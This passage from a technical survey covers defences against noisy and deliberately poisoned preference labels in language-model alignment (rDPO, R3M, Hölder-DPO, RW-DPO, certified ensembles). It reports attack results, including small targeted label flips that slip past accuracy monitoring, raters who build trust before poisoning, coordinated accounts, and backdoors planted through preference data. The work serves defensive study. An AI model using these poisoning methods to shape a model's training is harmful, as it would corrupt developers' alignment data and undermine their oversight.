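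The ensemble did much better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make OLMo-1B insert mentions of Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. Success rates fell for all four targets and all three models tested. The certificates cannot explain this, because with that many poisoned comparisons, all 20 subsets almost certainly contained some. One possible reason is that each member was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, while the single model was trained on all of them. Testing a single model trained on one subset would help separate that effect from the effect of voting.

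Voting on every token also takes a lot of computation. In a separate test, the researchers used 500 models to choose which software tool an assistant should call. One answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware.

These certificates also assume that the attacker changes a fixed dataset. Developers often collect preferences in rounds, and the current policy generates the responses that raters compare in the next round. A poisoned label in one round can therefore change the comparisons that honest raters see in the next, across every subset, so the altered examples are no longer limited to those the attacker changed directly.

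*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It considers an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned example in response. When a fixed share ε of the incoming data is poisoned, the paper certifies an upper limit on the model's average loss in the long run, but does not guarantee any individual prediction. The protection comes from regularisation, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step, so the effect of each old example fades. With a regularisation strength of σ, the direct contribution of poisoned examples to the size of the parameters averages at most ε/σ. Stronger regularisation lowers this limit but also weakens what the model learns from honest data.

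Bose and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer, using ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Poorly chosen learning rates and regularisation left the model vulnerable, but using the certificate to choose them lowered the limit on the damage. The reward model was only a linear formula applied to features from BERT, an older language model, and the researchers leave deep reward models to future work. The analysis also assumes that honest data always come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes what honest raters see.

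## Weighting single comparisons when raters are unknown

When a dataset such as Anthropic-HH has one label per comparison and no rater identifiers, the developer can't score raters or count votes. The only evidence against a label comes from the rest of the dataset. A model trained on all the labels may confidently predict the opposite one, and some methods use that disagreement to identify suspect labels. Simpler methods assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped and apply the same correction to each.

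### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the responses say. Let L(label) be the usual log-loss on the reported label, and L(reversed) the log-loss if the label had gone the other way. Their method, rDPO, minimises:

Loss = [(1 − ε) × L(label) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

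The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the log-loss on the correct labels. Suppose the correct label is A and the model gives A a probability of 90%, so the log-loss on the correct label is 0.105. With ε = 0.2, the observed label is A 80% of the time, with a corrected loss of −0.627, and B 20% of the time, with a corrected loss of 3.035. The average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105.

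The correction also undoes the shrinkage in the earlier example, where flipping 20% of the labels reduced a 90% preference to 74% and the margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Under rDPO, at a margin of 2.20, each label for A pushes the margin up with a force of 0.433, and each label for B pushes it down with a force of 1.233. Since 74% of the labels are for A and 26% are for B, the average push is 0.32 in each direction, and training settles at 2.20, the true margin.

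Label smoothing, called cDPO when applied to DPO, resembles rDPO but adds the loss term for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. In the same example, its margin settles at 0.59, which is further from the true margin than plain DPO's. It limits overconfidence but doesn't restore the margin lost to flipped labels.

Noise still weakens the guarantee on rDPO's error. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the policy's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where 1 − 2ε is the average rater's edge. The limit is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so matching the limit for clean labels takes 2.8 times as much data when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are.

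The method also needs the right ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing by cross-validation. Setting ε too high can exaggerate preferences. If clean labels favour A 90% of the time but the developer assumes that 10% are flipped, rDPO's estimate of the true preference is (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 100%, and the best-fitting margin is infinite.

Using one rate for every label also wastes information. Suppose half the labels come from perfect raters and half from raters who flip 40% of their labels at random. The overall flip rate is 20%, so rDPO is right on average, but it can't give more weight to the better half. Weighting raters by their edge would extract 44% more information from the same labels, by the formula used earlier for close comparisons.

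### Absorbing or ignoring contradicted labels

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a separate shift δ to the margin of each comparison:

P(label) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ)

R3M penalizes each shift δ by λ × |δ|, which keeps most shifts at exactly zero. When the model strongly contradicts a label, a positive δ adds less to the loss than changing the reward model to fit the label would. Solving for the best δ shows that it raises the label's probability to 1 − λ. The label's influence on the reward model is then λ, however badly the label fits. R3M therefore caps a suspect label's influence but never removes or reverses it. A low λ also limits the influence of good labels. At λ = 0.3, every label to which the model gives a probability below 70% gets a shift, including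 many with a probability above 50%.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that capping a label's influence is not enough, and that the influence should fall toward zero as the label's contradiction of the model becomes extreme. Hölder-DPO, the loss they propose, has this property, which statisticians call redescending. If the current model gives a label probability p, the gradient of the loss pushes the model with a strength proportional to p^γ × (1 − p)², where γ is a tuning constant that they set to 2.

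The table shows how strongly one label moves the margin under each method. The scales differ between methods, so values are best compared down each column. A negative number means the label moves the margin against the preference it records.

| Probability the model gives the label | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.2 | rDPO, ε = 0.2 | R3M, λ = 0.7 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
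| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 0.001 |

Hölder-DPO learns mainly from labels on comparisons where the model's margin between the two responses is still small. At γ = 2, a label for A and a label for B on the same comparison always have equal and opposite effects on the margin, so with a 74% majority the margin grows indefinitely instead of stopping at 1.05 or 2.20. The loss is therefore good at learning which response is better but not how much better it is.

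The guarantees for the two methods rest on different assumptions about wrong labels. The error bound for R3M includes a term proportional to the share of wrong labels, so the bound approaches zero as the dataset grows only if that share does too. If the share stays at 10%, more data can't bring the bound to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues allow a fixed share but assume that a correctly trained model would give flipped labels almost no probability. That is plausible when one response is much better, but when the true reward margin is 1, a label favoring the worse response still has a probability of 27%.

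Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on Llama-2 7B with unaltered human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before preference training. The win rate rose from 59.9% with DPO to 64.1% with R3M on dialogue, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Training DPO once, dropping the comparisons with low margins and training again gave 62.6% on summaries but only 55.1% on dialogue, and used twice the training compute. R3M also scored above DPO when the researchers flipped 10% and 20% of labels at random.

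Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones:

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels with a high loss | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Both methods also estimate how many labels are wrong. On Anthropic-HH, R3M gave a nonzero shift to 1.2% of comparisons, while Hölder-DPO put the share of wrong labels at about 25%. With the earlier figures of 7% to 39%, these results leave the true share very uncertain. The estimates also depend on tuning. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO estimated 24% at γ = 2 and 41% at γ = 6.

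Removing the labels that Hölder-DPO flagged in Anthropic-HH improved every training method tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. But many of the removed comparisons involved harmful requests where both responses gave the requested information. Yeh and colleagues found similar cases when they re-examined the dataset. These comparisons have no right answer, so the gain may come from dropping ambiguous comparisons as much as from removing mistaken labels.

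### One weight for each comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, give every comparison its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the reported label, and let m = 2p − 1 be the agreement between model and label, which runs from −1 to 1. Their method, RW-DPO, assumes that the label reports the true preference with probability w and its opposite with probability 1 − w:

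P(label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2) × m

At w = 1 this is p, as in ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2 it is 1/2 whatever the model predicts, so the label has no effect on training. At w = 0 it is 1 − p, as if the label were reversed. Unlike the weights used in resampling, w doesn't multiply the loss, and a label has no influence at 1/2 instead of at 0.

If all the labels from rater k share one weight q, the formula becomes Crowd-BT, the rater-level model. If every label in the dataset shares the weight 1 − ε, it becomes the exact likelihood for a known flip rate ε.

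Giving every label its own weight creates a problem that shared weights don't have. The best-fitting w is 1 for any label that the model supports and 0 for any label that it contradicts, so a bad model could explain the data by reversing whatever didn't fit. Luo and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on u = −log w:

Penalty = λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty is zero at full trust (w = 1) and rises steeply as w first moves away from 1, so a mild contradiction isn't enough to shift w. It then levels off, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite and a strong enough contradiction can outweigh it.

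Training alternates between the weights and the policy:

1. Train with plain DPO, with every w at 1.
2. Divide each comparison's margin by a measure of the typical spread of margins, and compute m from the result. Without this step, more and more labels would look suspect as margins grew during training.
3. Set w to 1 for every label that the model supports or contradicts only mildly. Lower w for the others, by more when the contradiction is stronger.
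4. Train the policy with the new weights and return to step 2.

Two settings control how far a weight w can fall. With the values used for language models, w starts to fall when the model contradicts a label by more than 0.85 times the typical spread. At twice the spread, w settles at about 0.64, meaning training treats the label as if it came from a rater who is right 64% of the time. No weight can fall below 0.54, so these runs discount labels but never reverse them. Other values allow reversal, for example when the contradiction exceeds 1.87 times the spread.

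### What one label can reveal

Even a perfect model of the true preferences can't reliably tell whether a single label has been flipped. Suppose the true margin between A and B is known to be d in A's favour, and the label is equally likely to be faithful or flipped. A faithful label favours A with probability σ(d), and a flipped one favours B with that probability. The best rule is to call the label faithful if it says A and flipped if it says B. This rule is wrong whenever a faithful label happens to favour B or a flipped one happens to favour A, which in both cases has the probability:

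1 − σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

| Margin | Best possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2.2 | 10% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

The error comes from the rater's ordinary inconsistency, because nothing in the label distinguishes an inconsistent choice from a flip.

Usually fewer than half of labels are flipped, so it takes a larger margin to conclude that a particular label was flipped. If 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a margin of 1 has only a 23% chance of being flipped. At a margin of 2.2, the odds against a rater genuinely making the surprising choice and the odds against a flip are both 9 to 1, so a flip is the more likely explanation only above that margin.

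Finding every flip is even harder, and Luo and colleagues prove that it requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If each of 10,000 comparisons had a margin of 9.2, which means a preference of about 10,000 to 1, we would still expect about one mistake.

Pooling labels from one rater avoids this limit because every label depends on the same unknown, which is whether the rater reports faithfully. Suppose a rater either always reports faithfully or always reports the opposite, with equal odds, and judges comparisons with a margin of 1. The developer infers which type the rater is by checking whether most of the labels match the known preferences. This inference is wrong 27% of the time with one label, 6.5% with nine, and 0.7% with 25, which is the same error rate as for a single label at a margin of 5. The error falls because the rater's inconsistent choices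 average out, although each comparison is as unclear as before.

When a rater flips only some labels, pooling the labels shows how often the rater flips them but not which ones are wrong. Training can still use this rate, because a shared weight of 0.8 corrects the expected effect of 20% flips without identifying any of them. Estimating the rate takes many labels. If q is 0.8 and every margin is 1, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1 with 10,000. Several labels on the same comparison help in a similar way. Luo and colleagues note that without them, an intermediate weight such as 0.7 can't be estimated for a single comparison, because the comparison has only one yes-or-no label.

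Unlike a shared weight, separate weights can reflect differences in a rater's reliability across topics. If a rater is careful about cooking and careless about law, a single q averages the two. RW-DPO can discount just the rater's labels on law, provided that the model has learned enough about law from other labels for its predictions to contradict this rater's.

### Experiments with random flips

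Luo and colleagues first simulated comparisons with a linear reward, where they knew which labels were wrong. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the error in the estimated reward relative to its true size was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.38 for RW-DPO. The exact likelihood with one shared flip rate did almost as well as RW-DPO (0.385 against 0.381), so separate weights added very little when the flips were random. All the methods estimated the reward's direction, meaning the relative importance of its features, about equally well. Random flips mainly shrink the margins, so the methods could differ only in how well they restored the scale.

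Separate weights were better at locating errors on easy comparisons. When the team flipped only labels with a true margin of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean labels. It flagged 70% of the flips when the minimum margin was 1.5 and 98% when it was 4.5, consistent with the single-label limit. But the team tuned every method's settings in these simulations on a set of clean labels, which a developer with anonymous data would have to collect.

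The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. The strongest baseline was *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which uses the standardised margin to split each comparison between three possibilities: a correct label, a reversed label and a tie. It then mixes a normal loss, a reversed loss and a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction.

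The table shows how often each model's answers to 2,000 prompts beat those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, averaged over three runs. A separate reward model judged the answers. Both rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
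| rDPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The win rates of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did not fall as the flip rate rose, and both methods beat DPO trained on unflipped labels. They probably did not do this by identifying the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the clean ones, so at every flip rate at least half the labels it flagged were clean. PLC-DPO's correction targeted flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were just as good. Luo and colleagues calculated that correction from the final model, so it may have been better targeted earlier in training.

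Other results from the same experiment support the same conclusion. On clean test comparisons with 30% of the training labels flipped, RW-DPO predicted the preferred response 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO, which had the worst win rate. The win rates were also flat only after a second pass through the data. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped, although it stayed above DPO's. Both methods may improve generated answers partly by changing how far the policy moves from its starting point, which would help with or without wrong labels.

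Rankings also vary between research teams. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, Cho and colleagues report a mean win rate against DPO of 60.5% for PLC-DPO and 55.5% for the next-best method. They also found that RE-PO lost to plain DPO on six of seven benchmarks when they tested it on Qwen2.5-7B without added label flips, whereas Cao and colleagues had found that it usually improved on DPO. Luo and colleagues did not include R3M or Hölder-DPO in their language-model test, so the results above are not enough to rank all these methods.

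### When the first fit points the wrong way

RW-DPO assesses the reliability of labels using a model trained on those same labels. Its proof of consistency assumes that the first fit already points in nearly the right direction. The proof also covers only linear rewards and labels that are either fully faithful or fully reversed, and it applies only under settings that none of the reported experiments used. In the language-model runs, the first fit lasted only 43 of 621 training steps.

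Random flips usually satisfy the assumption about direction because they weaken the learned preference without changing its direction, but flips that depend on the responses can change it. Suppose each comparison has two features, the difference in accuracy and the difference in length between its responses, and that comparisons are spread evenly in all directions. The true preference depends only on accuracy, but the labels follow a preference tilted 36 degrees toward length. The tilt makes 36/180, or 20%, of the labels wrong. Plain DPO learns the tilted preference. Hardly any label contradicts that preference, so RW-DPO leaves nearly every weight at 1. Luo and colleagues describe this kind of case and expect their method to stay near the wrong preference.

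Their simulations show a milder version, in which labels were flipped more often at one end of a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO's direction was off by 16 degrees and RW-DPO's by 14. At 40%, both were off by more than 58 degrees.

Bukharin and colleagues tried another non-random pattern on simulated robots, reversing the labels on the comparisons with the largest true differences. With about a quarter of the labels reversed, R3M still did better than ordinary training, but on three tasks it reached only 16 to 26% of the reward of an agent trained on the true reward.

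Rater identifiers would not help in the length example, because every rater who judged one of the affected comparisons got it wrong. They would help if only some raters were biased toward longer responses, because the other raters' labels would differ. Without identifiers, the developer needs trusted labels on a sample of comparisons, including ones where the more accurate response is shorter. Even a small sample would reveal the problem in this example, where 40% of the labels on those comparisons are wrong. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can create the same pattern.

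## Deliberate poisoning and raters who earn trust

An attacker who chooses which labels to falsify can do far more damage than a careless rater who makes the same number of mistakes. Random errors are spread across all topics and mostly weaken the learned preferences. The attacker's false labels all push in the same direction on one behaviour, so they can reverse the model's preference about that behaviour while leaving the rest of the model almost unchanged.

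### Why chosen errors do more harm

Take 10,000 comparisons in which honest labels favour the better response 80% of the time. One topic accounts for 200 of them, with 160 labels for the better response and 40 for the worse one. The table shows what 100 flipped labels do to that topic:

| | Labels for the better response | Labels for the worse response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 160 | 40 | 1.39 |
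| 100 random flips across all topics | about 159 | about 41 | 1.35 |
| 100 chosen flips on this topic | 60 | 140 | −0.85 |

After the attacker flips the chosen labels, the reward model scores the worse response higher on this topic. Its agreement with ordinary test labels drops by only about 1.2 points, because the topic makes up 2% of the test. With 1,000 test comparisons, sampling error is about that large, so a developer who monitors overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

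Methods that look for labels the model contradicts would now suspect the 60 remaining honest ones.

### How few labels have been enough

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, measured how often a poisoned reward model scored a response of the attacker's choice above others. The most extreme result came from safety comparisons and a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, where flipping 0.3% of the labels gave a success rate close to 100%. Other settings took more:

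| Setting | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons, language model | 0.3% | nearly 100% |
| Product recommendations | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product recommendations | 5% | 100% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |

Overall accuracy changed little, especially when the attacker flipped 5% of labels or fewer. The attack also affected the policy. After the full RLHF process, its success rate was 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%, compared with under 1% with none flipped.

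The researchers then tried three defences on the language model: removing statistical outliers, removing the labels with the highest loss, and a training method that adds random noise. None made much difference, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped. The noise method did better on product recommendations, where it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% with 10% of labels flipped.

The attacker in these tests could flip any label in the dataset, whereas a real rater can falsify only the comparisons they receive. But a few raters sometimes supply much of the data. Wu and colleagues note that 70 raters produced the roughly 330,000 comparisons in their safety dataset, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. Poisoning 0.3% of that dataset would take about 1,000 labels, a fifth of what the average rater supplied. Wu and colleagues recommend using many raters, giving each a small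 part of the data, and collecting several labels for each comparison.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 language models in eight scenarios in *PoisonBench*, a benchmark for attacks on preference data. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The effect of an attack grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, so there was no obvious threshold below which poisoning had no effect. Researchers have also used poisoned preference data to plant backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

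*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses in theory how many comparisons an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a complete target policy. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, so doubling the honest data doubles the number of poisoned comparisons needed but doesn't change their share of the data. Nika and colleagues also find signs that, when the attacker's target is far from the starting model, DPO stays closer to that model than RLHF with a reward model does. Their attacker knows the whole training setup and can create whatever responses the attack requires, which makes it stronger than a rater who only picks between two given responses.

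Yang and colleagues study flipped labels instead of added comparisons, using DPO with a simple policy in which a response's log-probability is a linear function of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. In that model, flipping one label changes the gradient of the training loss by a fixed amount, whatever the policy's current parameters. Let g be the gradient of the loss on honest data at the attacker's target policy. Training settles on the target only if the flips cancel g, so the attacker needs at least this many:

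minimum flips = ‖g‖ / (2τ)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and τ is DPO's penalty strength. With a length of 100 and τ = 0.1, no attack with fewer than 500 flips can reach the target exactly. This is only a lower limit, and more flips may still fail if the available comparisons don't push in the right directions. In large neural networks, the effect of a flip depends on the current parameters, so the bound doesn't apply directly.

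The formula also helps explain why narrow attacks need few poisoned labels. If the target policy differs from the honest one only on a topic with few honest labels, g is small because those few labels provide most of the evidence against the target. If the target changes behaviour on every topic, the poisoned labels have to counteract honest labels across the whole dataset.

Both analyses cover offline RLHF, where the dataset is fixed before training starts. Yang and colleagues also cite attacks on online RLHF, where raters judge responses from the current policy. If that policy has learned a harmful behavior, it produces more examples for hostile raters to reward, but honest raters also see those examples and can reject them. This correction is weakest on rare prompts, which few honest raters receive.

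### What weighting does to different hostile raters

How well reliability weighting works against an attacker depends mainly on how much of the attacker's record looks honest. The table assumes that honest raters are right 80% of the time and that weights follow the edge rule, with negative weights set to zero. The developer can measure reliability accurately in the first four rows, but in the last row uses the majority vote among three accounts as the answer key.

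| Hostile behaviour | Estimated reliability | Weight relative to an honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses every judgment | 0.20 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always wrong on one topic, which makes up 2% of the rater's labels | 0.784 | 0.95 |
| Honest for 900 labels, then wrong for 100 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Two accounts that always agree, alongside one honest rater | 1.00 | 2.8 |

Weighting removes the first two raters completely, and the developer could even reverse the first one's labels, as TriTrust-PBRL does.

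The third rater is honest on 98% of their labels and picks the worse response on the other 2%. Their overall reliability is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784, only 1.6 percentage points below an honest rater's 0.80. If 15% of raters behave this way, poisoned labels make up 0.3% of the data. Edge weights lower that to 0.29%.

Weighting also does little to protect the topic itself. Hostile raters can reverse the learned preference there once they supply more than 37.5% of the topic's labels with equal weights, or 38.8% with reliability weights. So 15% of raters would not be enough if everyone labelled the topic equally often, but they could succeed if they happened to supply most of its labels.

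General test questions can't solve this problem unless the test is impractically long. To separate reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.784 by two standard errors, the developer would need about 2,500 questions per rater, assuming the attacked topic appears in the test as often as in ordinary work. Five questions on that topic would work better, because an honest rater would get all five wrong only 0.03% of the time, while this hostile rater always would. Testing 50 topics with five questions each takes 250 questions, a tenth as many. But the developer has to guess how narrow the target is, since a test on "business" may contain nothing about the one company the attacker cares about.

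Raters can also exploit the average by earning trust before they attack. If a rater's score covers their whole history, then after 900 honest labels they can give 540 wrong labels in a row before the score falls to 0.5 and their weight reaches zero. A longer honest record lets them give more wrong labels before that happens.

Giving recent labels more weight shortens that period. Suppose the score moves 10% of the way toward the rater's latest accuracy after every ten labels. A rater with a score of 0.8 who starts answering everything wrongly then falls below 0.5 after 50 labels, however long they were honest before. But the score depends on fewer labels, so it fluctuates more for honest raters, and a hostile rater can recover by behaving well for a while. In offline training, the developer can also score each period of a rater's work separately before training begins. That would expose the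 last 100 labels and keep the first 900. None of these remedies helps much if the rater mixes a few poisoned labels into honest work throughout.

Coordinated accounts can distort the majority vote used to judge each rater's reliability. In the last row of the table, one person controls two accounts that always give the same answer, so they win every majority vote and score 100%. The honest rater agrees with them on only 68% of comparisons and looks much less reliable. Weighting then gives each hostile account 2.8 times as much influence as the honest rater, although all three are right equally often.

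Crude coordination shows up as unusually high agreement between raters. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time should agree on about 68% of shared comparisons, and they would be very unlikely to agree on all of the first 100 by chance. But if accounts coordinate only on a few targeted labels, their overall agreement can look normal. The developer then has to look for unusual agreement within topics, or for evidence from outside the labels, such as shared payment details.

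### Tests with raters in the data

The largest test of rater weighting against attacks uses data from X's Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) analysed 45 million ratings that 412,000 people made in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Raters judged notes individually instead of comparing them, but each rating comes from an identifiable person with a record of past ratings.

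Their model predicts a rating as:

rating = average + rater's generosity + ρ × note quality + rater's ideology × note's ideology

The last term absorbs political agreement, so a partisan whose ratings are predictable doesn't automatically count as reliable. ρ measures how closely what remains of a person's ratings follows note quality, and it sets that person's influence on the quality estimates. The standard Community Notes model fixes ρ at 1 for everyone. The new model estimates it for each rater and never lets it fall below zero, so it can give a hostile rater's ratings no weight but can't count them in reverse.

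The researchers first tested uncoordinated attackers by replacing the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters with partisan votes, random votes or a constant "helpful". An honest rater had a higher ρ than an attacker about 96% of the time, even when attackers made up 58% of the active raters. The attackers still kept about half the influence of an honest rater, with an average ρ of 0.48 against 1.00 in the smallest attack and 0.62 against 1.12 in the largest. They kept this much partly because the model is designed to keep most weights close to 1.

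Coordinated attacks were harder to resist. The team formed 100 groups of real raters, each with at least 50 past ratings and a clear political leaning. Every group gave the lowest rating to a set of well-regarded notes from the other side. Goyal and colleagues measured the damage as the average squared change in the targeted notes' standardised scores, and weighting reduced it by 8.2 to 38.8%. Squaring makes the benefit look larger. The table converts the results into typical changes, in standard deviations of note quality:

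| Raters per group | Equal weights | With ρ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% |

The largest attack used under 2% of all raters. The weak result for the smallest groups is consistent with how raters earn trust, because each attacker there gave only about ten false ratings on top of at least 50 real ones. Attackers in larger groups each gave more false ratings, which should have lowered their trust scores further.

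The researchers acknowledge that someone could build a reputation with honest ratings and then use it to rate a few targets dishonestly. They suggest letting old ratings fade but did not test this. Their model starts everyone at ρ = 1, which gives a new account full influence. They note the alternative of starting at zero, which would make each account earn its influence but waste honest newcomers' early ratings. The choice matters because new raters are hard to score. When the researchers split each person's ratings in half and estimated sensitivity to quality from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with 500 or more.

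In a smaller experiment on language models, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) poisoned human preference data directly. Their paper, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trains a small model on human labels and uses it to label further comparisons for a larger one. Their method, CW-PO, weights each new label by the small model's confidence, 2p − 1, where p is the probability it assigns to its preferred response. This weight has the same form as the edge rule, but it measures one model's certainty about one comparison rather than a person's record.

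In the test, between 5 and 20% of the human labels were poisoned to favour harmful responses. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to that of the model before preference training, on prompts that test harmlessness:

| Poisoned human labels | With confidence weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| 10% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| 15% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
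| 20% | 65.1% | 62.2% |

Weighting made results slightly worse at 5% poisoning and better from 10% upward. As poisoning rose from 5% to 20%, the score fell by 4.2 points with weighting and 7.9 without. There is no result for unpoisoned data, so the total damage is unknown. In the paper's main experiments, scores often varied by 2 to 4 points between parts of the test set, so only the difference at 20% looks substantial.

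The weights also come from a model trained on the poisoned labels. Afzali and colleagues found that, as the share of poisoned labels rose, the small model disagreed with human labels more often and increasingly favoured harmful responses. A model that has learned a false preference well can be confident in it, and the weights it assigns then amplify the attack.

### Raters who misreport to get their way

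A rater who doesn't want to harm the model may still answer dishonestly to pull it toward their own views. Binary labels make this possible because Bradley-Terry training infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose.

Suppose five raters each label the same kind of comparison many times. Four lean toward B and honestly choose it 60% of the time. The fifth leans toward A and would honestly choose it 60% of the time. If all five label honestly, A gets 44% of the labels and the model ranks B higher. If the fifth rater hides their doubts and always chooses A, its share rises to 52% and the model ranks A higher. The fifth rater would also score higher than the four honest raters on a test of self-consistency.

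In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can get an outcome they like better by misreporting their preferences. They also show that a single strategic rater can push the policy arbitrarily far from what serves the raters as a group.

Removing the incentive to lie can lead to a worse choice for the group. If two raters prefer A by 1 point each and a third prefers B by 10, B gives the greater total benefit, 10 against 2. A rule that adds up reported strengths picks B, but raters can sway it by exaggerating. A majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but it picks A and loses most of the benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method (one where no rater gains by lying) does k times worse than the best policy in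 the worst case.

Their compromise is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward model to each rater's labels, takes the median of the raters' parameters, and then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for error in those estimates. One person who exaggerates can't move the median far. As the numbers of raters and labels grow, the result approaches the best policy, provided the data cover the relevant responses well enough. But each rater must supply enough labels to fit a separate model, which would be difficult with PRISM's 50 or fewer per person.

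### Guarantees for a limited share of corrupted labels

In another line of work, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that an attacker has altered at most a share ε of the comparisons, by changing the labels, the responses or both. This approach does not try to identify hostile raters or understand their motives.

Their method first estimates a range of reward models that could be correct given that much corruption. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable model in the range. This stops the method from choosing a policy for a high reward that a few corrupted comparisons could have created.

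The guarantee limits how far the policy's average reward can fall short of the best possible. If the data cover all relevant behaviour evenly, this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. With patchier data, it shrinks more slowly. If the limit is proportional to the square root of ε, for example, cutting corruption from 4% to 1% only halves it.

As with R3M, more data can't bring the limit to zero while the corrupted share stays the same. The developer also has to assume a maximum for ε, which is a share of comparisons, not of raters.

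An average can also hide a targeted attack. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a guarantee that the policy loses at most 0.01 on average still allows it to fail completely on a topic that makes up 1% of prompts. Certificates for individual predictions address targeted attacks more directly, but they hold for far fewer altered labels.

### Trusted labels against a hostile majority

All these defences weaken as the share of hostile raters grows, and when most raters are hostile, the labels alone can't show who is honest. If 20% of raters are honest, for example, the other 80% could form four groups of the same size, each as consistent as the honest raters and each supporting a different reward model. Nothing in the labels would distinguish the honest group from the other four.

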